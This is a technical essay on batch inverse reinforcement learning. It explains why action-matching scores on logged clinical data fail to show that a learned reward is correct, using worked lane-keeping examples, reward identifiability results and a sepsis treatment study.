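# Why offline accuracy metrics fail to certify a learned reward in batch inverse reinforcement learning

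## What batch inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what action matching measures

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The goals are represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, high where the agent gets something it wants. In batch inverse reinforcement learning (batch IRL), researchers have only a fixed set of recorded expert behaviour and can neither collect more nor try anything out. Hospital records are a typical case. Researchers who infer a reward from such records usually measure success by action matching, the share of held-out recorded situations in which the model picks the action the expert took. A model can do well on that measure even if its reward is wrong.

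### The decision problem behind a treatment log

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) models how clinicians treat low blood pressure in intensive care, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. Each trajectory is one patient's stay, recorded hour by hour. The state $s$ each hour consists of 14 clinical variables and the time. The clinician then chooses one of four actions $a$: no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a bolus of intravenous fluid, or both.

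The usual model for such a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process. Besides states and actions it has transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, here the chance of each possible set of measurements one hour after a given treatment. It has a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of a reward $t$ hours ahead to $\gamma^t$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; the treatment habits of the clinicians in the log are one, the expert policy $\pi_E$. The value of a policy under a reward $R$ is the discounted sum it can expect to collect:

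$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The Q-value, $Q^\pi_R(s,a)$, is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Suppose the reward is 1 for every hour with blood pressure on target, minus 0.3 for each dose of vasopressor, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The patient's pressure is low now and the stay ends after three hours. With the drug, pressure is on target in the second and third hours; without it, only in the third. The Q-value of treating is $-0.3 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.41$ and the Q-value of waiting is 0.81, so a clinician with this reward treats. The same clinician would treat at any penalty per dose below 0.9, so the recorded choice only loosely constrains the reward.

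A policy also determines which states come up at all. Clinicians who treat early will see few patients in deep shock, and a policy that waits will see more. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, writes this as the discounted occupancy of a policy, the long-run share of time it spends in each state taking each action:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

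Expert states are the states in the log, distributed according to how often the expert visits them. Induced states are those a policy reaches when it acts for itself. The difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift, and it matters whenever someone trains and scores a model on expert states but intends to let it choose actions itself.

### Copying the actions, matching the performance, recovering the reward

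Behaviour cloning (BC) is supervised learning of the expert's action from the state, and it involves no reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives BC's objective as maximising the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs. For the blood-pressure log, the policy is a classifier with 15 inputs and four outputs.

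Apprenticeship learning aims instead to perform as well as the expert under the expert's own reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. If a policy's totals lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its value lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of bounded size, including the true one. The algorithm alternates between finding weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights, which it adds to the set. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that this procedure need not recover the underlying reward, since the guarantee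 depends on matching the feature totals.

In the strict sense, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to recover the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In practice, this aim gets mixed with that of learning a policy, because IRL is often an intermediate step towards one. Benac and colleagues distinguish that use from what they call the descriptive purpose, where the reward itself is the goal. The distinction matters for testing because any reward that leads to a good policy is sufficient for apprenticeship learning, but it may still mislead a person who wants to interpret it.

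People do want to read the learned reward, both to explain decisions and to audit them. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) asked what clinicians are optimising for when they give vasopressors, because clinicians find it hard to list everything they consider. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) explains treatment choices as preferences over what would happen under each option, such as a smaller tumour against worse side effects. For auditing, Lee and colleagues proposed comparing the goals that clinicians act on with the goals they state.

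The other motive is to choose actions in situations the log doesn't cover. Abbeel and Ng noted that the whole field rests on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2021) argue in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* that a slight change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays valid and can be used to plan again. If a hospital switches to a faster-acting vasopressor, a cloned policy keeps the old timing, but a planner with the right reward and the new transition probabilities can work out new timing. This only helps if the reward is correct for hours unlike those in the log.

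### Why hospital data leave little else to measure

Batch IRL works from a list of triples $(s, a, s')$, where $s$ is a state, $a$ is the action taken, and $s'$ is the state that followed. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), a recent batch method, gives the standard reason for using logged data, which is that interaction with the environment is often costly, risky or infeasible. Two things that would settle an evaluation are missing, because the log doesn't contain the reward and nobody can try a candidate policy on patients to see how they fare.

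When researchers have a simulator, they can also run the learned policy in it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns its reward entirely offline, but tests it on a simulated maze and a simulated robot kitchen by training a new policy on that reward and running the policy in the original environment. In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) ran each trained policy for 300 live episodes on simulated control tasks and reported the true reward it earned. For intensive care records they had no true reward, so they reported action matching on held-out patients, which they described as standard practice. Lee and colleagues likewise called action matching the "primary quantitative performance metric" for judging whether IRL is finding a reward consistent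 with clinical practice, thereby treating the score as evidence about the reward and not just about the policy.

Arora and Doshi compare the alternatives, and their comparison amounts to an explanation by elimination:

- The distance between the learned and the true reward requires the true reward. It also misleads, since rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged while a small error at a few state-action pairs can change behaviour a great deal.
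- The difference between the learned and the expert policy can look small when they part ways in a single state, even if that state decides the outcome.
- The loss in value under the true reward avoids both faults but requires the true reward and the true transition probabilities.
- The percentage of demonstrated actions that the learned policy reproduces requires only the log. Arora and Doshi note that it is "limited to the demonstration".

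Of these measures, only action matching is straightforward to compute from hospital records. It also takes little computation and allows methods that learn a reward to be compared with methods that don't, which helps explain why it is still used. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compares methods by how well they predict students' recorded decisions in a tutoring system. Live trials are possible in classrooms, and Islam ran one in which the learned policy improved test scores over an expert-designed baseline. That policy came from the distribution-matching method of Jarrett and colleagues, which learns a policy without an intermediate reward, so the trial was good evidence about a policy but did not show how useful a learned reward would have been.

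### What the score averages

Let $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_N,a_N)$ be the held-out pairs, and let $\hat a(s)$ be the action to which the model's policy gives the highest probability in state $s$. Action matching is

$$\mathrm{AM}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat a(s_i) = a_i\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 otherwise. As $N$ grows this approaches the probability of agreement in a state drawn from the expert states. The policy under test contributes only $\hat a$. The clinicians who produced the log supplied every state in the average.

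Several related measures also use only states from the log. Top-3 matching counts a success if the expert's action is among the model's three most probable. With four treatments this is a lenient test, since random guessing passes it three times in four. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is, for a given treatment, the chance that the model assigns it a higher probability in an hour when clinicians gave it than in an hour when they did not. Log-likelihood is the average of $\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ over the held-out pairs, so it improves with well-judged confidence as well as with correct top choices. Behaviour cloning maximises the same quantity in training.

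The score is an average over the expert's hours, so common and easy decisions dominate it. Benac and colleagues built a simulated navigation task in which the expert's only real choice was whether to turn left or right in one central region, based on information the learner could not see. A conventional IRL model matched the expert on nearly 100% of steps outside that region but on 67.9% inside it.

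They also describe how the score can fall for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as incomplete records. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the database omits blood pressure. If nothing else in the record separates the two groups, the best available rule is to choose B every time. That rule matches 75% of decisions, and an analyst might conclude that a quarter of the doctors acted badly.

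The action-matching score also doesn't distinguish models that contain a reward from models that don't. On intensive care decisions about antibiotics and ventilation, Jarrett and colleagues found that behaviour cloning agreed with clinicians 69.6% of the time. The batch IRL method of Lee and colleagues reached 68.2%. It is impossible to tell from these two figures which model inferred a reward, or whether that reward was correct.

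### From a reward to a score

A learned reward $\hat R$ has no action matching score of its own. To get one, researchers pass it to a planner, a reinforcement learning algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest value under $\hat R$. In the batch setting the planner must estimate the consequences of actions from the same log. The planner returns a policy $\hat\pi$, and the researchers compare that policy's top choices with the clinicians':

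$$\hat R \;\longrightarrow\; \text{planner} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat\pi \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{AM}(\hat\pi)$$

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the planner can produce the same policy from different rewards. The final step loses more information about the reward because it keeps only the top-ranked action in each logged state. The planner also affects the result. If it starts from a cloned policy, as in the sepsis study of Lee and colleagues, it may return a policy close to the clone for reasons that have little to do with $\hat R$. A poor planner can also produce a bad policy from a correct reward.

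A high score at the end of this chain might seem to support three different claims. One is that the policy usually does what the clinicians did in states like those in the log. Action matching on held-out data tests this claim directly, and that may be enough for a tool that predicts the next treatment order.

It does not extend to the same policy in charge of a patient, because after its first departure from the clinicians' practice the policy meets states that they rarely produced. Sun and van der Schaar count the mistakes that matter here over induced states:

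$$\ell(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}\big[\pi(s_t) \neq a^*_t\big]\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory generated by the policy and $a^*_t$ is the action the expert would have taken. They cite a theorem in which the worst-case bound on a cloned policy's mistakes grows as $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate on expert states. The growth is quadratic because one mistake can lead to more. For a 48-hour stay with one action per hour and 95% action matching, multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives 2.4 mistakes, while $T^2\epsilon$ is about 115. That is more than the number of hours in the stay, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Training on the policy's own states reduces the growth to $T\epsilon$, but it requires an expert to label those states, which isn't possible with only a closed log.

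The re-optimisation claim is that a new policy trained on $\hat R$ alone, without behaviour cloning, would serve patients well. Transferring the reward to a new drug or ward depends on this claim. Action matching could provide evidence for it only if the scored policy was itself trained on $\hat R$ alone, and even then only at states in the expert data.

The remaining claim, recovery, is that $\hat R$ is the reward the clinicians were pursuing. Explanation and audit both depend on it. Kang shows that behaviour alone determines a reward only up to certain changes that leave the behaviour the same. Even with that qualification, recovery is a stronger claim than good performance. Abbeel and Ng guarantee a policy as good as the expert's, whether or not the reward weights behind it resemble the expert's weights.

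Regret puts a number on "serve patients well". It is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{R_E}(\pi') - J_{R_E}(\pi)$$

where $R_E$ is the expert's true reward. Arora and Doshi's loss in value is nearly the same quantity, with the expert's policy in place of the best one, and the two coincide when the expert is optimal. Regret and action matching can move independently. If fluid and a vasopressor would serve a mildly hypotensive patient equally well, a model that picks the one the clinician did not pick loses a match and incurs no regret. A model that agrees with the clinicians in 98 hours out of 100 can incur a great deal, if the other two are the hours in which the patient is going into shock.

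## A two-state example in which a wrong reward matches 95% of expert actions

High action matching does not guarantee low regret, even in a two-state problem that can be solved by hand. A car is either in its lane (L) or off it (U). In L the driver can steer, which keeps the car in the lane with probability 0.95, or drift, which always takes it off. In U the driver can return to the lane or stay off it, and either choice always succeeds. The true reward is 1 for each step in L and 0 for each step in U, and the discount factor is 0.9.

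### A car that leaves its lane for good

The best policy under the true reward is to steer in L and return in U, and the expert follows it. Let $V(L)$ and $V(U)$ be the expected discounted reward from each state:

$$V(L) = 1 + 0.9\,[0.95\,V(L) + 0.05\,V(U)], \qquad V(U) = 0.9\,V(L)$$

Solving the two equations gives $V(L) = 1/0.1045 = 9.57$ and $V(U) = 8.61$. Now suppose a batch IRL method returns the reward in the last column.

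| State and action | Next state | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, steer | L (0.95) or U (0.05) | 1 | 1 |
| L, drift | U | 1 | 0 |
| U, return | L | 0 | 0 |
| U, stay | U | 0 | 0.95 |

The optimal policy under the learned reward steers in L and stays in U. Staying off the lane forever has value $0.95/(1-0.9) = 9.5$, and steering in L, then staying off after the first slip, has value $(1 + 0.045 \times 9.5)/0.145 = 9.845$. Drifting in L has value $0.9 \times 9.5 = 8.55$, which is less than 9.845, and returning from U has value $0.9 \times 9.845 = 8.86$, which is less than 9.5.

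The expert's car slips on 5% of its steps in L and returns one step later, so in a long log it spends $1/1.05 = 95.2\%$ of its steps in the lane. The learned policy picks the expert's action on exactly those steps, so its action matching is 95.2%. If the log contains no slips, action matching is 100%. This is plausible for a short log, since 20 steering moves in a row pass without a slip 36% of the time.

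Under the learned policy, the car first slips out of the lane after 20 steps on average and never returns, because the policy chooses the wrong action in the rare off-lane state. The policy's true value from L is $1/0.145 = 6.90$ against the expert's 9.57, a regret of 2.67. A discount factor of 0.9 understates the damage because it gives little weight to anything beyond the first 20 steps or so. With a factor of 0.99, the learned reward leads to the same policy, but the policy's true value is 16.8 against the expert's 95.3. Over the first 100 steps, the expert's car is in the lane for about 95 steps and the learned policy's for about 20. The learned policy therefore does what the expert would do in about 20% of those steps.

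Computing the match separately for each state would expose this reward, provided the log has some slips, because the match is 100% in L and 0% in U. It would not expose a similar reward that gives 0.8 instead of 0.95 for staying off the lane. Returning is the better choice whenever that value is below about 0.86, so the policy is now exactly the expert's. It matches 100% of actions in a log of any length and has no regret, although the learned reward for a step on the verge is still four fifths of that for a step of good driving. The error shows once the verge turns muddy and an attempt to return works only half the time. The driver should keep trying under the true reward, but under the learned reward staying put is worth 8 and trying to return is worth 7.82, so a planner leaves the car on the verge.

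### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called the problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. A reward $R$ fits an expert who takes action $a_E$ in state $s$ if no other action has a higher Q-value:

$$Q_R(s,a_E) \ge Q_R(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

A reward of zero everywhere makes every Q-value zero, so any behaviour satisfies the condition with equality. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this. Any other constant reward fits equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add a case at the other extreme, a reward that is positive for the expert's action in each state and zero for every other action. For the lane expert, this reward is 1 for steering and 1 for returning, which just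 restates the policy as a reward.

Every policy is optimal for the zero reward, so its action matching score depends on how the planner breaks ties. Picking between the two actions at random gives 50%. A planner that starts from a copy of the expert's policy can leave it unchanged and score 100%.

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell used linear programming to find one that separates the observed policy from its alternatives by the widest possible margin. In the lane problem, this works well if the reward may depend only on the state and must lie between −1 and 1. The widest margin then comes from a reward of 1 in L and −1 in U, which is the true reward apart from scale and a constant. The method succeeds here mostly because of the state-only restriction, which rules out the wrong reward in the table because that reward differs between two actions in the same state. The same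 restriction would also prevent a model from representing a clinician's reluctance to give another dose of vasopressor.

Newer methods also need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate the expert's policy by a form of behaviour cloning, then pick one compatible reward by least squares. They describe it as a canonical representative of the rewards that fit. Their guarantees concern how quickly the estimate approaches this representative, which need not be the expert's true reward.

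### The log of the expert's own action probabilities

Many IRL methods assume an expert who is only approximately optimal and sometimes takes the lesser action. The usual model adds a bonus for randomness, the entropy of the policy, so that the expert maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much randomness is worth. The best policy for this objective, called soft-optimal, is unique:

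$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $Q$ and $V$ include the future entropy bonuses. A constant reward now implies a driver who picks actions uniformly at random, so it can't explain an expert who visibly prefers some actions to others. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a main reason for adding such a term.

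Another empty solution takes its place. Set $\lambda = 1$ and let the reward be the log of the expert's own action probabilities, $R(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Suppose the soft value is zero in every state. Then $Q(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \gamma \cdot 0$, and

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$$

which agrees with the supposition. The soft-optimal policy is $\exp(Q - V) = \pi_E$, the expert's. The transition probabilities and the discount factor dropped out along the way, so the result holds for any values of either.

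Jeon and colleagues reach the same point from another direction. With this reward, the objective above becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Planning with the log-policy reward therefore means copying the expert in every state the planner reaches.

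A driver steers 98% of the time in L and returns 90% of the time in U. The log-policy reward is −0.02 for steering, −3.91 for drifting, −0.11 for returning and −2.30 for staying. The resulting policy's top choices match 97.4% of the driver's actions, and no policy can do better because the driver's own choices vary. The policy also has the highest possible log-likelihood. Yet the four rewards are just the logarithms of the driver's action probabilities, so a reader can't learn from them why the driver acts that way.

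Now suppose the car's controls are reversed, so that steering takes it out of the lane and drifting keeps it there with probability 0.95. A planner with the true reward switches to drifting and keeps the car in the lane on 95% of steps. With the log-policy reward, the soft-optimal policy still steers 98% of the time and keeps the car in the lane on 48% of steps.

Real methods learn this reward or something close to it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method that trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the learner's and extracts a reward from it. In the method's simplest single-step form, this reward converges to exactly $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. They called it "entangled" because it scores each action by what the best policy did in the training environment. Cao and colleagues note that maximum-entropy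 IRL, a widely used family, often treats action probabilities as proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that the expert doesn't look ahead. Taking the logarithm of any behaviour-cloning model's outputs also produces such a reward. Jarrett and colleagues' clone of intensive care decisions would then count as a reward model, with its score unchanged.

Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards compatible with a soft-optimal expert are exactly those of the form

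$$R_v(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

for some function $v$ of the state, which turns out to be the value function of the resulting problem. The log-policy reward is the case $v = 0$. In the lane problem a reward consists of four numbers, one for each state and action. The policy fixes two of them, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and leaves two free. A longer log is no help, because the theorem already assumes that the expert's policy is known exactly.

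An expert who always takes the best action reveals even less. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this behaviour shows which action has the highest value but not how much higher that value is. That is why the learned reward for staying off the lane could rise from 0 to about 0.86 without any visible effect.

### Potential-based shaping

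The terms in $v$ are an instance of an older result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. Multiplying by a positive number is one. They showed that one can also choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add the discounted change in it:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

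In a trajectory's discounted return, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ added on entering a state $s'$ cancels the $\Phi(s')$ subtracted one step later, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This term is the same for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best.

Let the potential be 0 in L and 5 in U. The shaped reward is then 1 for a step that stays in the lane, 5.5 for a step that leaves it, −5 for returning and −0.5 for staying off. Anyone reading these values would conclude that the driver enjoys leaving the lane and hates coming back. The best policy is still to steer and return, so a planner using this reward would choose the right actions, but a reward like this would mislead a hospital that wants to explain or audit its clinicians' goals.

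Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of change may make a suboptimal policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) summarises shaping as the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies under arbitrary transition dynamics. In a single known environment, other changes can preserve them too. For example, the reward of 0.8 for staying off the lane is not a shaped version of the true reward, and it led to the expert's policy only because returning always worked.

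### What survives a change of conditions

Whether an ambiguity in the reward matters depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by listing which changes to the reward are undetectable from each source of data and which make no difference to each use. If the environment stays fixed and the only aim is to compute an optimal policy, the standard kinds of expert trajectories are sufficient in the limit of infinite data. The rewards that fit may differ greatly but lead to equally good policies. Zero and constant rewards are exceptions because they allow the expert's policy without singling it out.

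Rescaling a reward by a positive number remains harmless for an ordinary planner when the dynamics change, as does adding a constant to every step if the process never ends. If episodes can end, as a hospital stay does, an extra reward per hour favours longer stays. The shaping theorem, as Skalse and colleagues state it, avoids this by requiring the potential to be zero in terminal states.

Shaping is safe in new conditions only if the reward depends on the actual next state and the discount factor stays the same. Batch methods usually return a reward for a state and an action, with the next state averaged out under the old dynamics. In the shaped lane example, drifting has a fixed reward of 5.5 because it used to lead off the lane every time. Suppose that in a better car, drifting leads off the lane only half the time. Steering is still better under the true reward, but a planner using the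 fixed 5.5 favours drifting and keeps the car in the lane on 67% of steps instead of 95%. The log-policy reward fails for the same reason, since it equals the expert's true reward shaped with the expert's soft value function and averaged over the old dynamics.

Letting the reward depend on the next state creates a different ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that one can move reward between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same. Steering in the lane problem could have a reward of 0 when the car stays in and 20 when it slips, since a 5% chance of 20 averages 1. No amount of data from the old car can distinguish this reward from the true one. If the car gets tyres that slip only 1% of the time, however, steering is worth 0.2 per step. Drifting still has a reward of 1, so the optimal policy repeatedly drifts out and returns, and the safer car spends half its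 time off the lane. They also prove a general theorem that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward compatible with the old data can have any expected value in the new environment.

Fu and colleagues tested how much this matters. They generated random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. When they restricted the learned reward to depend on the state alone, their method recovered the true reward up to a constant, and re-optimising the learned reward under new dynamics gave optimal behaviour. Doing the same with an unrestricted reward gave behaviour only slightly better than acting at random. They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to run and disabled two of its legs. A policy newly trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a policy copied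 from the intact robot.

The ranking reversed when conditions stayed the same. On the simulated running task Half-Cheetah, Fu and colleagues' unrestricted reward scored 1,839.8 and the state-only reward 891.9. On the intact robot, they scored 1,238.6 and 1,089.3. A researcher who chose between the two by performance in the original environment would have picked the one that failed to transfer. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives another example, in which planning in a new environment with an arbitrary compatible reward produced behaviour largely unrelated to the expert's.

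States that the expert never visits are a problem even when the dynamics stay the same. According to Skalse and colleagues, the reward there is almost unconstrained, except that it must not be high enough to make leaving the expert's usual states worthwhile. If steering never slipped, even an endless log would contain no steps in U, and the reward of 0.95 for staying there would fit perfectly. It would cause harm only if the car started on the verge. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for soft-optimal experts with continuous states, showing that their behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in states they have no chance of reaching.

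More varied demonstrations can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that observing soft-optimal experts with the same reward under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, identifies the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose the environments so that few demonstrations are needed. Both approaches require demonstrations from more than one setting, which a log from one ward may not contain. The analyst must also assume a discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, report that none of the three standard models of expert behaviour is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, although researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

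### Ninety-nine days of dull work

So far the expert's reward has been one of the candidates, but the method has failed to single it out. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, consider what happens when the model of the expert is slightly wrong. A person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal, and how the work leads to it, could be right every day, but a few small errors about the plan would bring it below 99%. Selecting the more accurate model would then mean selecting the wrong motive. The longer someone works towards a goal, the smaller the share of days on which the two explanations differ.

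Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. In real data, a person studying for an exam chooses some topics and skips others, and a model that includes the exam should predict those choices better. The correct explanation might therefore score higher on log-likelihood if the actions are fine-grained. They call the objection reasonable but point to a precedent in language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, so researchers expected models built on parse trees to beat n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, but the n-gram models did better on log-likelihood. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that tree structure matters mainly in uncommon sentences, which contribute little to an average, and that the same may be true of long-term plans.

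This argument is an analogy, and it shows only that the better explanation can predict less accurately. The log-policy reward gives a stronger reason to doubt that more detailed predictions will identify the correct reward. No model has a higher expected log-likelihood than the expert's true action probabilities, and the log-policy reward reproduces those probabilities exactly. With enough data, a correct reward can at best match the log-policy reward's likelihood on expert states, however detailed the actions are. The objection is stronger when data are scarce, because a model with the right goal may need fewer examples to predict well.

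If a short-cut to the goal appears, the model based on enjoyment predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work, while the model based on the goal predicts that they will take the short-cut. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on predictions like these, which are the most closely tied to the reward, instead of averaging over all predictions.

They doubt that even this would always be enough. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he expects to relapse anyway. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his choices correctly in a wide range of circumstances, including many that don't appear in any log. An assistant that acted on this model would offer him cigarettes, even though the model may be wrong about what he values.

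## Sepsis treatment: a warm start and a stopping rule that both depend on action matching

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and can lower blood pressure dangerously. Lee and colleagues used batch IRL to ask what intensive care clinicians are trying to achieve when they give sepsis patients vasopressors. The policy they trained on the learned reward matched the clinicians' doses 79% of the time. In an earlier preprint of the study, they argued that when their method finds a policy similar to the expert's, it has found a reward that produces the expert's behaviour. The 79% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the method started from a network trained to copy the clinicians and stopped according to how well its policy agreed with their actions on validation data.

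### From a treatment log to a reward

The method adapts Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which evaluates a policy by its feature totals (also called feature expectations). With a simulator, researchers can run a policy and add up the features. Lee and colleagues had only the log, so they had to estimate the totals of policies that nobody had followed.

They start by training a network they call TRIL, for transition-regularised imitation learning. One output predicts the clinician's dose $a$ from the patient's state $s$, as in ordinary behaviour cloning. The other predicts the patient's next state $s'$ from the state and the dose. The training loss adds the two errors:

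$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\big(a, \pi_0(s)\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\hat T(s,a) - s'\big\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the dose the clinician chose. The second term discourages the network from memorising individual patients. TRIL's dose predictions provide the warm start by serving as the first policy, $\pi_0$. The hidden layers shared by TRIL's two outputs also supply the features by turning a patient's state into a list of numbers, $\phi(s)$. Lee and colleagues then add the dose by appending one indicator for each dose level, which gives $\phi(s,a)$.

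A second network, the deep successor feature network (DSFN), estimates feature totals for any policy $\pi$. Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the totals from giving dose $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Each entry is a Q-value with a feature in place of the reward, so the network can learn it from single logged steps, as Q-learning does. Its training target is

$$y = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[\mu^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

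Next comes the reward, $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. A max-margin step looks for the smallest weights $w$ under which the expert's totals $\mu_E$ beat those of every earlier policy $\pi_j$ by a fixed margin:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu_j + 1 \ \text{ for every } j$$

The preprint puts the 1 on the other side of the inequality, presumably a misprint, since a reward of zero would then satisfy every constraint. Finally, a DQN (deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that approximates Q-values with a neural network) learns a policy for this reward from the same log. The DSFN evaluates that policy, and the loop repeats.

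The weak point is the term $\mu^\pi(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the dose that $\pi$ would give next. If the clinicians gave that patient a different dose, the log has no record of what $a'$ would have led to. Similarly, the lane expert in the previous section never drifts, so a network that evaluates a drifting policy from that expert's log has to extrapolate from the expert's steering. The same problem affects the planner. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) showed that extrapolation errors prevent standard algorithms, including DQN, from learning from a fixed batch that is unrelated to what the current policy would do.

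The warm start is meant to limit this problem. The log covers most of what a near-expert policy would do, and Lee and colleagues expected later policies to stay near the expert too. Other methods keep them there with a KL penalty towards a cloned policy. But a policy that matches 80% of doses still chooses a different dose from the logged one fairly often. If its disagreements are independent, it matches every dose in a 20-step stay only about 1% of the time. Clinicians' habits vary, so the log may contain similar patients who received the dose the policy chose, but some extrapolation remains.

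### Two earlier methods and a theorem about matching

Lee and colleagues compared their method, DSFN, with two predecessors. Klein, Geist and Pietquin introduced the first, LSTD-μ, in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011). LSTD-μ estimates feature totals from a log by least-squares temporal differences, a linear method for estimating Q-values. DSFN estimates the same totals with a neural network.

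The second is SCIRL, designed to learn a reward without repeated planning (Klein, Geist and colleagues, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, 2012). It first estimates the expert's totals $\mu^E(s,a)$, then trains a classifier that scores each action by $\theta \cdot \mu^E(s,a)$ and picks the highest-scoring one. Under the reward $\theta \cdot \phi(s)$, that score is the Q-value of taking the action and then following the expert's policy, so the classifier's weights are also the weights of a reward.

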